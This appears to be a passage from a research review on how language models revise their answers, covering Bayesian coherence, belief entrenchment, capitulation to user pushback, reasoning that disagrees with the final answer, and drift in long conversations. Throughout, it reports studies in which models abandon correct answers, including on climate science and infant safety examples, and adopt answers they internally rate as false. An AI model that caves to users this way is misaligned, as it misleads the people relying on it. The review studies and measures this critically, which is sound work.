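Statisticians call this the martingale property, a term from the theory of fair games, where a player's expected winnings are zero. A rational agent may expect its credence to change, but it can't expect a rise or fall on average. So if an objection lowers a model's confidence, the lack of one must raise it.

A model that gives way to everyone breaks this rule. Suppose the tester always objects, and the model's confidence in its answer still falls from 80% to 47%. At 80%, it would pay $80 for a ticket worth $100 if its answer is right. After the objection, it would sell the ticket for $47. It loses $33 whether or not the answer is right, and the loss was predictable in advance. Philosophers call a plan for extracting such losses a Dutch strategy, and use it to argue for conditionalisation. Critics reply that losing money is a practical failing, not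 a mistake about evidence, and that bets which look fair individually needn't look fair together.

Bas van Fraassen's Reflection Principle says roughly that someone who knows they will be 90% confident in a claim tomorrow should be 90% confident in it today. *Conditionalization* notes that the principle fails for people who expect to forget things or to think less clearly. The same exception could apply to a model whose accuracy falls in long conversations. Its answer at turn forty wouldn't deserve more trust just because it came later.

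Some philosophers think that what an agent should believe depends only on its present evidence, not on its past credences. *Dynamic Rationality and Disproportionate Belief* (Schwarz, 2025) argues against the old doctrine that belief should be in proportion to the evidence, because it conflicts with compelling norms on how beliefs change. The doctrine has some appeal for a system that rereads the whole conversation before every reply, since anyone could judge its latest answer from the context alone. But if the evidence were evenly balanced, a model could switch back and forth between two confident answers, and nobody could detect this by looking at a single turn.

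### How well models update

Researchers can test a model's updating without knowing the right answers, because the rules concern how its own probabilities fit together. Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, checked whether evidence moves models as far as it should by their own lights. In one example, a speaker is about to name a favourite author. The researchers measured how probable the model found "Jane Austen" and "William Shakespeare", before and after the speaker said "I prefer reading social observers". Separately, they measured how probable the model found that remark from a fan of each author. For two options c₁ and c₂ and a remark x, they compared:

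expected change = log [P(x | c₁) / P(x | c₂)]

observed change = log [P(c₁ | x) / P(c₂ | x)] − log [P(c₁) / P(c₂)]

Under Bayes' rule, new evidence should shift a model's odds by as much as the model's own probabilities imply. The Bayesian Coherence Coefficient is the correlation between the actual and implied shifts. Imran and colleagues calculated it over 6,460 cases in ten categories and found that it rose with model size, from 0.48 for a small GPT-2 model to 0.74 for a Qwen model with about 15 billion parameters. But every model shifted its odds too little. When the Qwen model's own probabilities implied that the odds should grow ninefold, they typically grew less than threefold.

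Because the coefficient is a correlation, a model that always moved exactly half as far as it should, on the logarithmic scale, would get a perfect score. So would a model with absurd but consistent ideas about what Austen's readers say. The researchers tested only models without the further training that turns them into chatbots, so their results don't show how a chatbot responds to a user who disagrees.

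In Kumaran and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, Gemma updated more than twice as far as Bayes' rule warranted when an adviser disagreed. This is compatible with the earlier finding, which concerned remarks that a model has to interpret rather than open disagreement. Models may learn too little from ordinary evidence and still give too much weight to being contradicted.

A model can also talk itself further into its first opinion. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, call this belief entrenchment. They had six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, reason about three kinds of question: forecasts from the prediction sites Metaculus and Polymarket, contested opinions from the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, and whether a machine learning conference would accept a paper. Another model read the reasoning and assigned a probability at each step. They then fitted a line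 to the changes:

Δb = β₀ + β₁ × b_prior + ε

Here b_prior is the earlier belief, Δb is the change from it, and ε is the error. The Martingale Score is the slope, β₁, which should be zero if the martingale property holds. A positive slope means high beliefs tend to rise and low ones tend to fall. With a slope of 0.1, a belief that starts at 80% moves about 5 percentage points further upward in one step than one that starts at 30%.

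When the models reasoned step by step, the slope was positive in 51 of 54 set-ups. It averaged 0.037 for forecasts, 0.086 for paper decisions and 0.103 for contested opinions. Telling the models to be critical of their first opinion hardly helped overall, but having a model debate a copy of itself reduced entrenchment. DeepSeek R1, which its developer had trained to reason at length, showed the least entrenchment. In forecasting, set-ups with steeper slopes were also less accurate. At a slope of about 0.04, the forecasts were less accurate than answering 50% every time.

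That link with accuracy matters because a positive slope could also have a more innocent explanation. If a model's first answer is too cautious, further reasoning should push it in the direction it already leaned. The poor forecasts suggest that excess caution doesn't fully explain the slope, but He and colleagues didn't show a similar link for paper decisions, and the contested opinions have no right answers to compare them with.

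It is also somewhat unclear whose beliefs the score measures. The judging model was instructed to give its own assessment, as an independent observer, after reading each step, so the slope may partly reflect how persuasive the reasoning was. Two human raters broadly agreed with the judge (correlations of 0.72 and 0.88), but each rated only about 20 problems.

The slope misses some failures. A model that lowered every belief by ten points would have a slope of zero, even though its changes would be perfectly predictable. The study also covers only a model's own reasoning, not its response to outside evidence. If someone applied the score to conversations in which the user always objects, a model that gave in would have a negative slope, because its high beliefs would fall and its low ones would rise.

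Beliefs can also shift when a model has learned nothing. In *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) tested language models for the martingale property, which requires a model's prediction for the next observation to match its prediction for one several steps later, given the same data. They found violations on artificial tasks and concluded that language models are not Bayesian in general.

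In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) had two small open models answer the same ordinary multiple-choice question many times in one context, where each model could see its previous answers. The models' probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. Most of this early drift disappeared when the researchers first put five answers from separate runs into the context. Training a model to match its early answers to its later ones also reduced the drift.

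The drift made the answers less accurate. On a test of common sense, a Llama model was right 78% of the time when asked once, but only 50% of the time when the researchers took its answer from a series of repeated answers. Using the five starting answers brought accuracy back to 78%. But steadier answers didn't always improve calibration, which is how closely a model's confidence matches its accuracy. Compared with asking once, using the five starting answers cut the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 25 points to 13 on a short exam-style test, but widened it from 11 to 20 on the common-sense test. A model that gives the same false answer every time satisfies the martingale property, which, as Kim and colleagues point out, is necessary for Bayesian reasoning but doesn't guarantee calibration.

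### Whose beliefs a model revises

These tests treat a model as a single agent with one set of beliefs. Hase, Hofweber and colleagues question that assumption in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (2024). They discuss changing the facts stored in a model by adjusting its weights, the numbers it learns in training, but many of the problems they list also arise in conversation.

A language model learns from text by many authors who disagree with one another. On one view, it simulates authors and has no beliefs of its own, so any belief it expresses belongs to whichever character the context calls for. Two conflicting answers might then come from two characters, neither of whom changed their mind. On another view, a model is more like a database, and any inconsistency is the fault of the people who built it. Hase and colleagues counter both views by noting that developers later train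 chatbots to be truthful and consistent. That training may be enough to give chatbots beliefs of their own, though nobody knows how far it succeeds.

In the AGM tradition, the philosopher Isaac Levi held that a belief set contains what someone is committed to believing, whether or not they believe all of it. A chatbot normally speaks as one assistant, and users rely on what it says, so it is reasonable to hold it to its assertions until it withdraws them. We may then be able to ask whether a withdrawal was justified without first settling what the model believes.

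It is often unclear which revision is justified. If a model learns that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots, it could conclude that both are American, both are Canadian, or both are from somewhere else. The right response also depends on background beliefs that researchers rarely check, so a surprising conclusion may follow sensibly from an odd belief. Revision also can't be exhaustive, because an agent that traced every consequence of each new fact would never get anything else done.

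The source of a claim matters too. Developers want a model to accept their corrections but resist false claims from users. Hase and colleagues point out that tests of model editing don't separate these aims, even though the aims require opposite behaviour. Pushback raises the same problem, because a model can't tell from "that's wrong" alone whether the person who wrote it is in a position to know.

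Hase and colleagues also tested whether changing one of a model's beliefs changes related beliefs as it should. They trained a small model from scratch on statements about an invented world, built from Wikidata, in which some facts make others more likely. For example, where people studied affects what jobs they probably have. They then edited single facts and compared the results with an exact Bayesian calculation. The model learned the edited fact every time, but when the edit should also have changed the most likely answer to a related question, it gave the right answer only 1% of the time.

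The model was tiny, and editing weights is different from persuading a chatbot in conversation, but the test would work on a chatbot too. If a model changes its answer and now states that a lease bans dogs, a user can ask whether the flat would suit someone with a terrier. If it answers yes, it has changed its statement about the lease but little that depends on it.

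## Giving way to a user's disagreement

A model that withdraws its statement about a lease but changes nothing else may be going along with the user. To measure how often this happens, researchers usually ask a model questions with known answers, object to its replies, and count how many correct answers it abandons.

### What counts as capitulation

A model capitulates when it switches to an incompatible answer because of pushback that gives no good reason to change. Since some answers would have changed anyway, the rate of capitulation for such objections is a difference between two probabilities:

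capitulation rate = P(change | objection) − P(change | no objection)

Suppose a parent asks whether a six-month-old can have honey, and the model answers no, because honey can cause infant botulism. The parent replies, "I'm pretty sure a little is fine." If the model then answers, "You're right, a little is fine," it capitulates. If it replies that it understands why the parent thinks so but repeats its warning, it is only being polite. If it replies that it is now less certain and suggests asking a doctor, it is hedging, which may be reasonable, since even a bare objection can be weak evidence. If the parent explains that the child is actually sixteen months old and the model then answers yes, it is legitimately revising its answer.

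A model can give way to a user by hedging. If it says that honey is unsafe and then replies "opinions differ on this" when the user disagrees, it has dropped its original claim without adopting the user's. Multiple-choice tests miss such cases because the model has to pick one of the listed answers.

Automatic scoring can also count a polite reply as giving way. Tran's main scoring rule credited a model with an answer if its reply contained the right name, even if the model mentioned the name only to reject it. In one test, a small Mistral model accepted 72% of the corrections by this rule, but 55% when another model read the replies in full.

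A model can capitulate only if it has already given an answer. If it agrees with an opinion the user stated at the outset, it may be sycophantic, but it hasn't contradicted itself. The answer it gives up can be right or wrong, though most experiments count only the right ones.

### The "Are you sure?" experiments of 2023

In the FlipFlop experiment (2023), Laban and colleagues challenged models' answers with replies such as "Are you sure?" The models changed many of their answers and became less accurate. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma and colleagues, 2023) found that sycophancy was common among commercial assistants. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) reports that chat models in experiments of this kind have dropped between 10% and 80% of their right answers, depending on the model and the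 wording.

Sharma and colleagues traced the behaviour partly to training. Developers train chatbots to produce replies that people rate highly, and people tend to rate agreement highly, so the chatbots learn to agree. This is still the usual explanation, but newer experiments suggest it is incomplete.

### Objecting and supplying an answer

Someone who writes "No, it was Hopper" both disagrees and supplies another answer. Tran separated these by asking small open models short factual questions and then sending one of several fixed follow-ups. In some, Tran asked again, agreed or objected without naming an answer. In others, Tran named a right or wrong answer. The table shows the results for Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B on 200 trivia questions. Before the follow-up, it got 119 right and 81 wrong.

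| User's follow-up | Right answers lost (of 119) | Wrong answers corrected (of 81) |
|---|---|---|
| Asks again | 5 | 0 |
| Agrees and asks again | 8 | 2 |
| "I think that's wrong" | 71 | 12 |
| States the right answer | 10 | 57 |
| Objects and states the right answer | 15 | 65 |
| States a wrong answer | 77 | 1 |
| Objects and states a wrong answer | 30 | 0 |

Tran attributes most of the losses after an objection with the right answer to the scoring rule.

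Tran concludes that the answer in the user's message has nearly all the effect and the objection almost none. That is a fair description of how errors get corrected. Stating the right answer without objecting corrected 57 of the 81 errors, while an objection alone, such as "I think that's wrong", corrected 12. But the objection alone also did a lot of harm, making the model give up 60% of its right answers and lowering its accuracy from about 60% to 30%.

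When the user simply stated an answer, the model corrected 70% of its errors if the user was right, but gave up 65% of its right answers if the user was wrong. A switch was therefore very little evidence that the user was right. The model did better when the user also objected, correcting 80% of its errors and giving up only 25% of its right answers. Perhaps an open challenge makes the model compare the two answers, but Tran didn't test this.

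Other models varied widely. Phi-4, a Microsoft model with about 14 billion parameters, dropped only 8 of its roughly 140 right answers when the user objected and suggested a wrong one, yet it corrected 50 of its roughly 60 errors when the user suggested the right answer. A small Llama model dropped 56 right answers and corrected 48 wrong ones. So even a fairly small model can accept most valid corrections while keeping most of its right answers when a user wrongly objects.

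Tran tested 27 everyday paraphrases of the follow-ups and found that the exact wording mattered less than whether the message contained an answer. Paraphrases that named the right answer led to corrections on about 28% of all questions, compared with 3% for those that named no answer. "I think it's" followed by the right answer worked about as well as a blunter correction.

Tran then tried other ways to change the 81 wrong answers that remained after one request to answer again. Repeated requests had corrected three by the tenth turn, and starting a new chat corrected none. When Tran gave the model the option to abstain, it declined to answer 94% of these questions, but also 62% of the questions it had answered correctly. Stating the right answer corrected 75% to 95% of the errors, depending on the phrasing.

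Tran preregistered the methods for two replications, which covered four models with up to 32 billion parameters. Under the planned scoring rule, messages that didn't supply an answer each corrected fewer than 15% of the persistent errors. Under an alternative scoring method, one Llama model reached 15% after a message that supplied no information.

Models can also accept a correction from a source other than the user. Tran also showed models a sentence retrieved from a reference document. When the sentence contained the right answer, the models corrected 67% to 76% of their persistent errors, compared with at most 12% when it didn't. But sentences without the answer also led models to abandon right answers. After reading one, three of the models kept 65% to 78% of their right answers, and the fourth kept only 30%. These models seem to respond to whatever looks like a new answer, whether or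 not the text supports it.

Tran's models answered briefly and without reasoning first, so these results don't rule out that a model could find its own mistakes by working through a question again. Even under these conditions, "Try again" corrected 10% of persistent errors on school arithmetic, a larger share than it usually corrected on trivia.

### What happens to the model's confidence

A model that has been persuaded should be confident in its new answer. Tran's four measures of confidence, taken before and after the user's message, help to test this. The table shows the average changes for Qwen2.5-7B in percentage points. The last column shows the change in the model's own estimate of how likely its answer was to be true.

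| User's follow-up | Stated confidence | Probability of answer text | Probe | "My answer is true" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks again | −10 | +14 | +15 | +1 |
| Agrees and asks again | −10 | +14 | +15 | 0 |
| Objects and states a wrong answer | −17 | +2 | −3 | −26 |
| Objects and states the right answer | −15 | +9 | +17 | 0 |

When the user asked again, the model's stated confidence fell, while the probability of its answer text rose. When the user corrected it, its accuracy rose from about 60% to 85%, but its stated confidence still fell. This model's stated confidence seems to depend more on how long the user keeps talking than on what the user says.

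The last column is the most relevant to capitulation. When the model swapped a right answer for a wrong one, the probability it gave to its answer being true fell by 85 points on average. It had adopted the user's answer but, when asked, rated it as probably false. When it corrected an error, the same reading rose by 15 points. This suggests that the model often gave way without being persuaded, though the evidence comes from one small model and one set of trivia questions. In tests of four other models, the readings also disagreed with one another, but not in the same pattern.

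Two researchers could study the same conversations and reach opposite conclusions about calibration, depending on how they measure confidence. After the user objected with a wrong answer, the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy shrank from 50 points to 38. When confidence was measured by the probability of the answer text, the gap grew from 23 points to 41.

### Whether firmly held answers survive better

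A model that weighs an objection as evidence should keep the answers it is surest of and give up mainly the doubtful ones. Yao and colleagues tested whether models do this. They used multiple-choice questions and read the probability that a model gave to each letter. From these they calculated how far the model's own answer was ahead of the one the user suggested, and how much of that lead the suggestion removed:

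lead = log p(own answer) − log p(suggested answer)

push = lead before the suggestion − lead after it

The model switches to the suggested answer only if the push is at least as large as the lead. If the probabilities are treated as degrees of belief, the push is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio the model implicitly assigns to the user's remark. That ratio should normally be about the same however sure the model is, so a user's opinion should change the model's answer only when the lead is small.

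When the user's suggestion ("I think the answer is B") came before the question, the strength of its push varied by at most a factor of two or three between loosely and firmly held answers. The lead of the model's own answer varied much more. Models that had finished training switched to the user's wrong answer on 12% to 52% of the questions they would otherwise have got right, but rarely on those they were surest of.

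The same sentence had a much larger effect when the user sent it after the model had answered. The models switched on 61% to 100% of these questions, and for most of them, being more certain made little difference. Yao and colleagues sorted each model's right answers into fifths by the size of the lead. In the firmest fifth, OLMo-2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, gave up every answer, and the finished Llama and Mistral models gave up nearly all. Tülu-3, which the same institute built from Llama, gave up between a third and three quarters at different stages of its training. Only Qwen2.5 was clearly less likely to give up answers when it was more certain, giving up nearly all of its least firm answers but about a quarter of its firmest.

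Yao and colleagues call this compliance, because an agent that weighed the user's opinion as evidence would keep its firm answers more often. Giving the user's opinion a fixed but enormous weight could also explain why a model gave up every answer, but that would hardly be more rational. To justify overturning an answer that the model prefers by 999 to 1, the user's remark would have to be at least 999 times as likely if the user were right as if the model were, and few users are that reliable on a general-knowledge quiz.

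Certainty did more to help models keep their answers when the user named no alternative. After "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the finished models typically gave up more than half of their least certain answers, and Llama gave up nearly all of them. In the most certain fifth, they gave up between 6% and 52%. This fits Tran's finding that an objection alone can make models give up many right answers. The two studies differ on which message makes models give up the most answers. In Tran's test, Qwen2.5-7B lost more right answers to a bare objection than to an objection with a wrong answer, so whether naming an alternative makes things worse may depend on the exact wording.

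Yao and colleagues could also compare models before and after each stage of training. A base model has only learned to predict text. Developers then usually train it to imitate example conversations, a stage called supervised fine-tuning, and after that to give replies that people or automated graders prefer. The study covered thirteen model versions from five families, most with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

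Claims placed before a question already influenced base models, and a professor's opinion influenced them more than the opinion of a stranger described as usually wrong. Yao and colleagues made ten such comparisons between sources or wordings, and base models matched their finished versions in 196 of 200 cases. Part of this effect is unrelated to trust, since merely mentioning an option, as in "One of the listed options is B", had at least half the effect of a professor endorsing it.

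When a user objected without giving a reason, the base models that could be tested kept most of their answers and almost never gave up the fifth they held most firmly. Every trained version gave way more often than its base model. This increase was already present after supervised fine-tuning, before preference training, which suggests that people's taste for agreement isn't the whole explanation. Tülu-3 gave way most after supervised fine-tuning and less after preference training, while OLMo-2 gave way more after each stage. The example conversations used in fine-tuning may teach models to apologise and change their answers, but the study can't show which part of the training is responsible.

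Training also made the models much surer of their answers, which can hide how susceptible they are to a user's opinion. The typical lead grew two- to twentyfold, while accuracy changed little on most of the tests. A model with larger leads switches less often even if the user's opinion pushes it just as far, and it also resists corrections when it is wrong. A model that rarely changes its answers therefore doesn't necessarily handle disagreement well, and training against sycophancy can likewise make a model ignore good evidence.

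These results come from models that gave a letter as their answer without reasoning first. Yao and colleagues tested larger models, up to 72 billion parameters, only when the suggestion came before the question, so it is unclear how a model's size affects whether it gives way in conversation.

### How much weight models give to disagreement

Kumaran and colleagues, from Google DeepMind and University College London, told Gemma how accurate its adviser was, so its updating can be compared more exactly with rational updating. The adviser's accuracy gave Gemma a reason to consider the advice, so its response resembles capitulation only to the extent that it updated more than the advice justified.

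When choosing between two answers, a rational agent should switch to an independent adviser's answer only if its confidence in its own is lower than the adviser's accuracy. With its first answer hidden, Gemma switched at much higher levels of confidence. Its threshold was about 77% when the adviser was 50% accurate, 92% when the adviser was 60% accurate, and 96% when the adviser was 70% accurate. Gemma almost always switched below each threshold and abruptly became much less likely to switch above it.

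Seeing its own earlier answer had the opposite effect on Gemma. The table shows, in percentage points, how far Gemma's final confidence in its first answer was above or below the level that Bayes' rule warranted.

| Adviser | First answer hidden | First answer visible |
|---|---|---|
| Gives no answer | 0 | +21 |
| Agrees | +5 | +9 |
| Disagrees | −30 | +9 |

With no advice and its answer hidden, Gemma was almost perfectly calibrated. Seeing its answer made it overconfident by 21 points, although this gave it no new information. When its answer was hidden and the advice disagreed with it, Gemma was underconfident by 30 points. An ordinary chat is most like the bottom right cell, where the model can see its answer and someone disputes it. There the two errors partly cancelled out, and Gemma was only slightly overconfident on average.

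But after adjusting for the boost from Gemma seeing its own answer, Kumaran and colleagues found that it moved twice as far as it should have when the adviser disagreed. Two large biases in opposite directions can produce that reasonable average along with many unreasonable individual answers. They may explain why users find chatbots both stubborn and too quick to apologise. A small change in how the conversation presents the earlier answer could make either bias the stronger one.

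OpenAI's GPT-4o showed both biases. Its early reasoning model o1-preview also stuck to answers it could see, but OpenAI didn't provide the probabilities needed to test how it weighed disagreement. A small DeepSeek model didn't follow the advice at all. These models are all old now.

### Reasoning that stays right while the answer changes

Many current models reason in writing before they answer, which gives researchers another way to see whether a model has been persuaded. In *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) challenged three open reasoning models for eight rounds after their first answer. The challenges included doubt, emotional appeals, claims that experts or most people disagreed, and suggestions of wrong answers, but no real evidence. Another model read each piece of reasoning, without seeing the question or the right answer, and reported which answer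 the reasoning led to.

In one case, Qwen3-32B answered a multiple-choice question about where the body has tonsil tissue and was then asked "Are you sure?" The model worked through the options again and concluded that its first answer, C, was correct, but then answered D.

When Qwen3-32B first gave up a right answer after a user disagreed, its reasoning often still reached the right answer. This happened 51% of the time on general-knowledge questions, 50% on a harder set of academic questions, and 55% when the model had to answer general-knowledge questions in its own words. It happened only 32% of the time on school arithmetic, where the answer is the last step of the calculation.

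With its reasoning mode switched off, the same model's written explanation supported the right answer in only 13% to 15% of such cases. Li and colleagues conclude that reasoning creates the gap between what the model works out and what it answers. The overall rates suggest a more favourable reading. On the general-knowledge questions, the model gave up right answers 12% of the time with reasoning on and 30% with it off. Multiplying these rates by the shares above gives the following:

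| Qwen3-32B | Reasoning right, answer changed | Reasoning not right, answer changed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning on | 6% | 6% | 12% |
| Reasoning off | 4% | 26% | 30% |

Reasoning removed most of the cases in which the model argued itself into the wrong answer, but few of those in which it reached the right answer and then gave a different one. The second kind therefore made up a larger share of the remaining cases.

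A second model, GPT-4o, checked 100 of the cases in which Qwen3-32B's reasoning was right but its answer was wrong. GPT-4o's label for what the reasoning concluded matched the original label in 86 cases, was "unclear" in 13 and differed in one. So the mismatch between reasoning and answer is mostly real, although some of the reasoning was less decisive than a simple label suggests.

It isn't clear what causes the mismatches. Li and colleagues stopped the model just before it named a letter and read the probability it gave each one. In 84% of the mismatched cases the right letter was the most likely, with an average probability of 82%. Some of the mismatches could therefore be sampling noise, since a model that gives the right letter a probability of 82% will still sometimes write another. But the mismatches were concentrated in the rounds where the user had suggested a particular wrong letter,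 and noise alone wouldn't produce that pattern. Li and colleagues suspect that the user's letter influences the model as it writes its final answer, after it has finished reasoning.

One attempted repair was to have the model rewrite its answer to match its reasoning whenever the two disagreed. This made things worse. On general-knowledge questions, 13% of the rewritten answers went from wrong to right, and 56% went from right to wrong. After several rounds of pressure, the reasoning mentioned the user's wrong answer as well as the right one, and the model often used the wrong one in its rewritten answer.

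The other two models gave in to users too rarely for firm conclusions. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B showed a similar mismatch, but based on only 14 and 17 cases. Google's Gemma 4 showed much less of it across 21 and 9 cases. The researchers ran Gemma with its own reasoning mode off and asked it to reason within its reply.

### Leading models in 2026

In November 2026, UNESCO and University College London published a test of whether leading models defend established climate science. The researchers challenged correct answers from 15 models, first with simple disagreement and then with claimed expertise and made-up evidence. *AI gets climate science right* (Global Issues, 2026) reports that every model gave way at least some of the time, and some even endorsed the claim that carbon dioxide isn't the main driver of climate change. *AI models abandon climate facts at the first sign of user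 push-back* (Das, 2026) reports that accuracy fell by 31 to 35 percentage points under sustained pressure. Without pressure, the models had answered 90% of neutral questions correctly, according to *UNESCO study finds AI models abandon climate science when challenged* (Kitson, 2026).

The most quoted figure from this test, about eight in ten, is the share of changed answers that changed at the first sign of disagreement, not the share of challenged answers that models gave up. A fall of 31 to 35 points means that models gave up roughly a third of their right answers by the end. If eight in ten of those changed at the first step, simple disagreement overturned about a quarter of the right answers, and claimed expertise and made-up evidence together overturned less than another tenth.

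That first step is the clearest case of capitulation, because the user had offered no argument or evidence. Giving way to made-up evidence is harder to judge. A model that can't look up a citation has some reason to take it seriously, and on an obscure topic it might be right to change its answer. But on the main cause of climate change, one unfamiliar citation should count for very little against everything else the model has learned.

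Neither Global Issues nor Das gives results for individual models, so their figures don't show whether the best of the 15 lost a few answers or many. They also don't report how often the models changed an answer when merely asked again, or how often the models accepted a correction when they had been wrong. A model that never changed any answer would look perfect on their figures.

Some models keep most of their answers under pressure. With reasoning on, Qwen3-32B gave up only about 4% of its answers to school arithmetic problems over eight rounds of pressure. GPT-OSS-20B and Gemma 4 rarely gave way on general-knowledge or academic questions, though neither is among the largest models of 2026.

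## Gradual drift in long conversations

A model that holds its position when a user objects may still change its answer over a long conversation in which nobody objects. Suppose a couple are planning their wedding with a chatbot. Early on, it calls £15,000 a comfortable budget for eighty guests. Two hours later, after much discussion of string quartets and peonies, it calls the same budget tight. This is drift rather than capitulation or legitimate revision, because the couple neither disputed the first answer nor gave the model new prices or guest numbers. If a user had planned the conversation to produce the change, it would be manipulation, even if the model responded to the text in the same way.

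Drift also differs from noise, though one transcript can't show the difference. Noise would produce "tight" about as often at the start of the evening as at the end, while drift makes it more likely as the conversation goes on.

### Why answers drift

A model's own earlier messages influence what it writes next. Temkit (2026), in *AMEL*, measured this influence in conversations where users expressed no opinions. Twelve models answered yes/no questions, such as whether a piece of code was ready to use, either alone or after 5 to 50 earlier questions. When most of the earlier answers were the same, the next answer moved towards them by about 5 percentage points on average, and by about twice as much when the model was unsure. Five earlier answers had as much effect as fifty, so this kind of drift did not keep growing as the conversation got longer. Huang and Zhang had found the same influence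 when a model answers a question again, and Temkit's result suggests it extends to different questions.

Mistakes can also carry over from a model's earlier replies. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asked for code to group data with one method and later asked for a different method. The model kept a setting that suited only the first, which introduced a bug. In real conversations, a grading model flagged such "context pollution" in 14% of 729 replies by GPT-5.2. The researchers then replaced the model's earlier replies with unrelated text of the same length, and none of the 96 flagged problems they retested came back. This suggests that length alone didn't cause the problems, but the result was partly guaranteed because a model can't copy a mistake from a reply it can't see.

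Instructions may also lose influence. Developers usually put standing instructions in a system prompt at the start of the context. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) describes earlier research in which models departed from their instructions within eight rounds of conversation. The proposed explanation is that the instructions have less influence as the text after them grows.

Drift depends on the topic as well as the length of the conversation. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) tracked how far a model's internal activity moved from its usual state as a helpful assistant over conversations of up to 15 turns. The activity moved only slightly during coding and writing, but much further in therapy-like conversations and philosophical ones about AI. However, *ContextEcho* (2026) found drift in coding, in much longer sessions with 23 models. Some models drifted almost immediately, others after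 tens of steps, and one hardly at all. Compacting the context didn't reliably undo the drift, but a single message restating the intended role largely did.

Drift doesn't always keep growing. In *Drift No More?*, Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) had three open models play customers with set goals, and measured at each turn how far the models' word probabilities differed from GPT-4.1's. The gap levelled off, and reminders of the customer's goal at the fourth and seventh turns reduced it. The conversations were short, so the results are weak evidence about sessions lasting hundreds of turns.

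A model can also build on an early wrong assumption. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) found that models often attempt a full answer before the user has supplied all the details, then rely too heavily on that attempt. Morosini, Sun and Perakis (2026), in *Where Did We Go Wrong?*, give the example of a traveller who asks for a flight "not before 6 p.m." The assistant misreads this as "before 6 p.m." and from then on considers only earlier flights, so it can't suggest the right one however well it handles the other requirements. The traveller's rejection of a suggestion shows that something is wrong, but not which requirement the assistant misread.

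Morosini and colleagues' method gives each recorded requirement *i* a score:

cᵢ = sum of b(x) over every flight x that requirement i rules out

Here b(x) is the estimated probability, after the rejection, that the traveller wants flight x. The system removes a requirement with a high score, asks the traveller to confirm one with a moderate score, and leaves the rest unchanged. In free-form conversations on four subjects, this method needed 46% to 79% fewer extra turns to reach the right answer than the best alternative. Contradiction is desirable in such cases because the assistant can fix its mistake only by departing from what it said before.

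### Profiles and memories of the user

Many chatbots store information about their users, which can pull later answers towards the users' views. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*. For two weeks, 38 students at American colleges sent a chatbot their usual queries, averaging 90 each. The researchers then asked five models for advice on ten personal conflicts, with and without these exchanges as context. They adapted the conflicts from Reddit posts in which other users had judged the poster to be in the wrong, and counted how often a model failed to suggest that the poster had done anything wrong.

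| Model | No context | Change with student's conversations | Change with profile drawn from them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | not significant |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | not significant | not significant |

For three of the models, a short profile had a much larger effect than the conversations it came from. But the profile came with an instruction to personalise the answer, which may explain part of the difference.

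Jain and colleagues also had participants rate two models' explanations of political topics. The explanations moved closer to a participant's views only when the model could infer those views from the conversations, and the shift was about a quarter to half a point on a four-point scale. An explanation can suit its reader and still be accurate, so this shift isn't necessarily a fault.

Some models became more agreeable even when given unrelated conversations. In Zewe's report for MIT News, *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable*, Jain suggests that length may sometimes matter more than content. Newer evidence suggests that content matters more. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models and counted agreement only where the user's claim needed correcting or qualifying. Long generic text slightly reduced such agreement,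 while a matching profile placed just before the question raised it by 7 percentage points. Conversations with a different person also raised it, so the models weren't only matching the user's own views.

Memory systems can worsen drift by storing the user's claim without the model's reply. Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026), in *Recalling Too Well*, wrote conversations in which a user expressed a misconception, then tested models on a related question. GPT-5.2 switched to the answer the user's view favoured on 6% of the moral questions it had answered correctly without any history when it read the full conversation, and on 41% when it saw only what a memory system called Mem0 had extracted. With Mem0, it made little difference whether the assistant had challenged the misconception, but the rate fell to 7% if the user had accepted the correction. Accurate memories also corrected many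 of the models' mistakes, so making models ignore stored information would lose that benefit.

### Changes after reading and research

Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct test of whether context changes a model's opinions in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*. They had a model answer a question, complete a long task, and answer the same question again. They measured stated beliefs by asking the model to choose between supporting and opposing a position, and behaviour by giving it a task in which each possible action implies a position, much as booking a vegan restaurant might imply support for veganism.

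In the headline result, GPT-5 changed 54.7% of its stated beliefs after ten rounds of discussion with another model that argued the opposite side, so this was a response to persuasion rather than drift. Two other tasks came closer to drift. In one, models read up to 80,000 words of political writing, and in the other, they researched similar subjects on the web. The table shows how often their positions on 51 political questions changed afterward.

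| Model | Reading: stated belief | Reading: behaviour | Research: stated belief | Research: behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 27% | 23% | 11% | 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 18% | 18% | 11% | 15% |
| GPT-5 | 14% | 10% | 2% | 10% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13% | 26% | 10% | 24% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 12% | 9% | 10% | 8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 7% | 16% | 5% | 11% |

After reading a text, the models generally stated beliefs closer to its politics. Longer conservative texts tended to move them further, while progressive texts had most of their effect early. The models leaned progressive to begin with, so they had more room to move in the conservative direction. Doing research changed their stated beliefs less than reading did, perhaps because the research agents collected short excerpts instead of whole books.

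Stated beliefs were an unreliable guide to behaviour. After doing research, GPT-5 changed 2% of its stated beliefs but 10% of its actions, so asking only for its opinions would have missed most of the change. However, the smallest shifts could be noise, since the figures compare answers before and after a task.

### Long-run accuracy as a Markov chain

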